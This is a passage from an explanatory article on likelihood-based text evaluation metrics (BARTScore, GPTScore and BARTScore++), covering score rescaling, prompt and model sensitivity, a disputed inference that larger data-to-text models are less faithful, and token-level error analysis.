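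Within either direction, rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers to a single question, but it can change which system has the better average. Suppose two references score −0.1 and −1.0 given themselves. System A's answers score −0.5 and −2.0, and system B's score −0.25 and −2.5. A has the better raw mean (−1.25 against −1.375), but B has the better rescaled mean (0.40 against 0.35).

An unfamiliar scale also makes strange results harder to notice. In another test, Shi and colleagues removed the relevant documents for 100 questions to see whether their models had memorised the answers. The unmodified model declined to answer 6 and had a rescaled BARTScore recall of 20.7%. A model trained to admit ignorance declined 70 but had a higher recall, 26.2%, while a similarly trained model declined 64 and had a recall of only 16.7%. Shi and colleagues write that recall was lower for both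 trained models, which is true of BERTScore but not of the 26.2% BARTScore figure, which may be a misprint.

### One low score, several causes

The false profit sentence in the earlier example had a mean log-probability of −0.77 because of one very improbable word. A true sentence whose ten tokens each had a value of −0.77 would get the same score. A very short text can also score low, regardless of its content.

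Scoring the text again without the source, as PMI requires, can narrow down the cause of a low score. If the text is still improbable compared with other texts, unusual wording is the likely explanation. An unusually low PMI is a reason to check the content, but it doesn't prove there is an error.

### Does the named quality matter?

Unlike BARTScore, GPTScore has a separate prompt for each quality, so a user could easily assume that the "factually consistent" score measures factual consistency.

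Fu and colleagues compared GPTScore with and without the instruction that names the quality being scored. The table shows the average correlation with human ratings on SummEval for the 19 scoring models.

| Quality rated by people | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.380 | 0.402 |
| Consistency | 0.404 | 0.414 |
| Fluency | 0.358 | 0.372 |
| Relevance | 0.313 | 0.322 |

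The correlation with consistency ratings is 0.404 even without the instruction, when nothing in the prompt mentions consistency. Adding the instruction, which names the quality, raises the correlation by 0.010. This gain may not come from the name, because the instruction also asks the model to generate a summary, which could improve the score for every quality. The instruction's effect varies more across individual models than across the averages. It raised the coherence correlation of the smallest OPT model from 0.334 to 0.376, but lowered the fluency correlation of the smallest Flan-T5 model from 0.356 to 0.347.

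The comparison also needs to show how well the fluency prompt's scores agree with the consistency ratings. If they agree as well as the consistency prompt's scores do, the choice of prompt makes no practical difference. A stronger test would add one error at a time to good summaries. Suppose that, under the fluency prompt, a missing word lowers the score by 0.30 and a wrong number lowers it by 0.20. Under the consistency prompt, falls of 0.31 and 0.21 would mean that the requested quality has almost no effect on the score, while falls of 0.15 and 0.45 would mean that it does have an effect.

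*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reports tests of this kind on prompted judges. A judge's grades for one quality can agree better with human ratings of a clearly different quality than with their ratings of the same quality. The judges' grades for different qualities also resembled one another much more than people's grades did. Even GPT-4 confused qualities when it graded texts altered to damage one specific quality. No equivalent study of GPTScore seems to have been published, so it is unknown whether its prompts for consistency and fluency rank summaries differently in a useful way.

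In dialogue, GPTScore rates a reply by how likely the model is to answer "Yes" to a question about it, and the wording of that question can change the rankings. With the question "Is this response interesting to the conversation?", the GPT-3 model text-curie-001 had a correlation of 0.308 with human ratings of interest. Asking whether the reply was interesting, specific and engaging raised the correlation to 0.486, and adding correctness and relevance raised it to 0.514. This was slightly higher than the 0.501 that text-davinci-001, a model about 26 times as large, achieved with the original question.

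However, a question about five qualities at once probably measures general quality more than interest. Fu and colleagues also used the human ratings to choose the order in which they added qualities, so the improvement might be smaller on new conversations.

### Changing the prompt or the scoring model

Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "in summary" to BARTScore, which helped with some qualities but not others. On Newsroom, averaging over all the phrases raised the correlation with informativeness from 0.646 to 0.686. On QAGS-XSum, where the summaries are freely worded, it lowered the correlation with factuality from 0.184 to 0.094. Yuan and colleagues found the effect on coherence and fluency hard to predict. The correlation with coherence rose on Newsroom (0.679 to 0.701) but fell on SummEval (0.448 to 0.407).

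Adding worked examples to a GPTScore prompt does not reliably improve the metric either. Fu and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on two collections of restaurant descriptions, BAGEL and SFRES. The examples raised the average correlation with fluency ratings from 0.329 to 0.434 on BAGEL but lowered it from 0.309 to 0.261 on SFRES. A user who chose the better prompt for one collection would have chosen the worse prompt for the other, even though the subject was the same.

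The scoring model matters at least as much. With the same question about interest, the five GPT-3 models, ordered from the smallest to the two largest, had correlations of 0.166, 0.064, 0.308, 0.501 and 0.224. The last is for text-davinci-003, the newer of the two 175-billion-parameter models. A reported GPTScore is therefore hard to interpret without the exact model and the full prompt.

This also affects whether other researchers can repeat the results. Fourteen of the 19 models in Fu and colleagues' study are OPT, Flan-T5 and GPT-2 models with public weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and read off the probabilities. The other five are GPT-3 models used through OpenAI's paid service. Repeating those results requires OpenAI to keep offering the same versions and to return log-probabilities for user-supplied text, which few commercial services do. The dialogue experiments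 used only GPT-3 models, so repeating them depends entirely on this access. A newer model wouldn't be an adequate substitute, given how much the two largest GPT-3 models differed.

### A published inference about larger models

In *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) fine-tuned twelve models from five families to describe tables and other structured data in words. To measure faithfulness, they converted the data to plain text and computed BARTScore for each description given that text. They report the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the exponential of the usual BARTScore.

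In the three families of larger models (OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2), the largest model scored lower than the smallest in 13 of 15 comparisons. Mahapatra and Garain conclude that larger models may be less faithful, and advise using smaller ones where errors are dangerous, such as in medical reports.

Most of the differences are tiny. One of the larger falls was for Llama 2 on restaurant descriptions, where the score went from 0.094 to 0.089. Making one token three times less probable in a 20-token description would have the same effect. Larger models may express the same facts in words that are less probable under BART. By contrast, PARENT, a metric that compares the words of a description with both the data and a reference, rose in nine of the same 15 comparisons and fell in four.

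Deciding between the explanations would require annotators to check the same descriptions for unsupported facts without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers could also compute BARTScore without the data as input. Wording would explain the lower scores if the larger models made no more errors than the smaller ones but their text was less probable even without the data.

Mahapatra and Garain (2024) came close to this check in a follow-up, *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*. They used the same twelve models and five datasets with four other automatic metrics, and concluded that larger models are generally more factually consistent. Three students also checked descriptions by six of the models against the data. The table compares the original study's BARTScore results with the share of descriptions in which the students found incorrect or irrelevant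 facts. Each cell gives the smaller model first.

| Family and dataset | BARTScore, original study | Descriptions with errors, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| T5, E2E | 0.091 → 0.093 | 23% → 15% |
| T5, DART | 0.067 → 0.068 | 32% → 22% |
| T5, WikiTableText | 0.072 → 0.072 | 37% → 32% |
| OPT, E2E | 0.057 → 0.050 | 19% → 16% |
| OPT, DART | 0.063 → 0.063 | 25% → 22% |
| OPT, WikiTableText | 0.068 → 0.065 | 18% → 14% |
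| Llama 2, E2E | 0.094 → 0.089 | 12% → 12% |
| Llama 2, DART | 0.073 → 0.074 | 15% → 17% |
| Llama 2, WikiTableText | 0.062 → 0.061 | 21% → 17% |

BARTScore was lower for the larger model in four of the nine rows. In three of those rows, the students found fewer errors in the larger model's text, and in the fourth they found no change. Errors increased in only one row, and BARTScore rose in that row.

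This is strong reason to doubt the original inference but doesn't settle the matter, because the students read different texts. In the follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller models by another method and generated all the texts by choosing words partly at random, whereas the original study used beam search. The human sample was also small. The paper describes 20 descriptions per model and dataset, judged by majority vote, but that would give only multiples of 5%, and the reported percentages include other values, so its account of the procedure must be incomplete or wrong.

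*Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (Mahapatra, Roy and Garain, 2025), a later paper from the group, again leaves BARTScore out of its metrics. It finds that, in most cases, an exponential curve fits the relation between model size and inconsistency better than a power law does. An exponential curve can rise or fall, so the title doesn't mean that errors increase as models grow.

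### Reading the individual tokens

A likelihood metric computes a log-probability for every token, so its user can see which words lowered the score. COMET and other metrics that output only an overall score don't provide this breakdown.

*Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (Lu, Ding et al., 2022) gives an example in which the reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday" and the hypothesis is "Jerry went to the bookstore happily with friend Friday". BARTScore gives the whole sentence −3.81 and the word "Jerry" −15.90, a probability of about 1 in 8 million. After "Jerry" is corrected to "Mike", the word "happily", which has no basis in the reference, gets −13.21. Anyone who saw these word scores would immediately find both errors.

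The other values are harder to interpret. In the corrected sentence, the wrong day, "Friday", gets −4.82, but the correct name, "Mike", gets −4.44. A threshold that flags one could easily flag the other. The correct word "friend" gets −4.70 because the "my" that should come before it is missing. Token scores help a person find places to check, but they don't identify errors by themselves.

### BARTScore++: separating kinds of error

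Lu and colleagues turned this inspection into a metric, BARTScore++. It separates explicit errors, such as a wrong name or an added word, from implicit ones, such as slightly awkward phrasing. The idea comes from human evaluation of translations, where annotators deduct more points for major errors than for minor ones.

The program first sets aside hypotheses that are too bad to repair, based on their overlap with the reference or their share of improbable tokens. It then corrects the others step by step:

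1. Find the token with the lowest probability.
2. List the ten tokens that the model considers most probable at that position.
3. Try deleting the token, replacing it with one of the ten, or inserting one of them.
4. Keep the version with the best BARTScore.
5. Repeat a fixed number of times, or stop early if the score gets worse.

In the bookstore example, the corrections raise the score from −3.81 to −1.24. The result still has "went" instead of "goes" and lacks "on", which count as implicit errors. If y is the hypothesis, y* the corrected version and r the reference, then

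explicit distance = score(y*) − score(y)

implicit distance = score(r) − score(y*)

BARTScore++ = −(w₁ · explicit distance + w₂ · implicit distance)

All three scores are conditioned on r. If both weights are 1, score(y*) cancels out and the result is score(y) − score(r). For a given reference, this ranks hypotheses exactly as plain BARTScore does. The order can therefore change only if explicit and implicit errors have different weights.

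In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the reference describes the grand opening ceremony of an airport in Beijing. One system wrote "commissioning ceremony", which annotators considered a fairly small fault, and another wrote "delivery ceremony", which they judged much more severely. The "delivery" version nevertheless scored higher under plain BARTScore, at −1.375 against −1.544. The program corrected "delivery" to "grand opening", which gave that version an explicit distance of 0.491 and an implicit distance of 0.168. For the "commissioning" version, it counted the whole distance of 0.827 as implicit. With a weight of 1.4 on explicit distance and 1 on implicit distance, the "delivery" version scores −0.855 and the "commissioning" version −0.827, so the better translation ranks higher. With an explicit weight of 1.3, the "delivery" version would still have ranked higher.

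Lu and colleagues found that the ratio that agreed best with human ratings varied between 1 and 1.4, depending on which translation systems they compared. A user without such ratings therefore has no clear way to choose the weights.

BARTScore++ came first in 20 of 25 test settings, but its gains over BARTScore are mostly small. The table shows results without added phrases such as "in summary". The figures are correlations with human ratings, except for Rank19, where they measure how often the metric chose the correct sentence.

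| Test | BARTScore | BARTScore++ |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, five high-resource languages | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| Translation, five low-resource languages | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| SummEval, factuality | 0.381 | 0.385 |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.356 | 0.357 |
| QAGS-CNN | 0.735 | 0.740 |
| QAGS-XSum | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| Rank19 | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Hotel descriptions | 0.217 | 0.256 |

The translation figures are Kendall coefficients, so the gain for high-resource languages is about one more correctly ordered pair in 230. Of the 373 triples in Rank19, BARTScore++ got two more right than BARTScore did and one more than people did, though the paper describes it as beating people by a large margin.

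The method also relies on BART's probability estimates, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge can lead to wrong decisions. The program defines an explicit error as an improbable token that an edit can improve, whether or not the token makes the text false. It would probably treat "shaved" as an error in the odd but true sentence "March shaved twelve hundredths off the company's profit". But it might leave a plausible invention uncorrected, such as the Manchester museum in the summary about Frank Sidebottom's statue.
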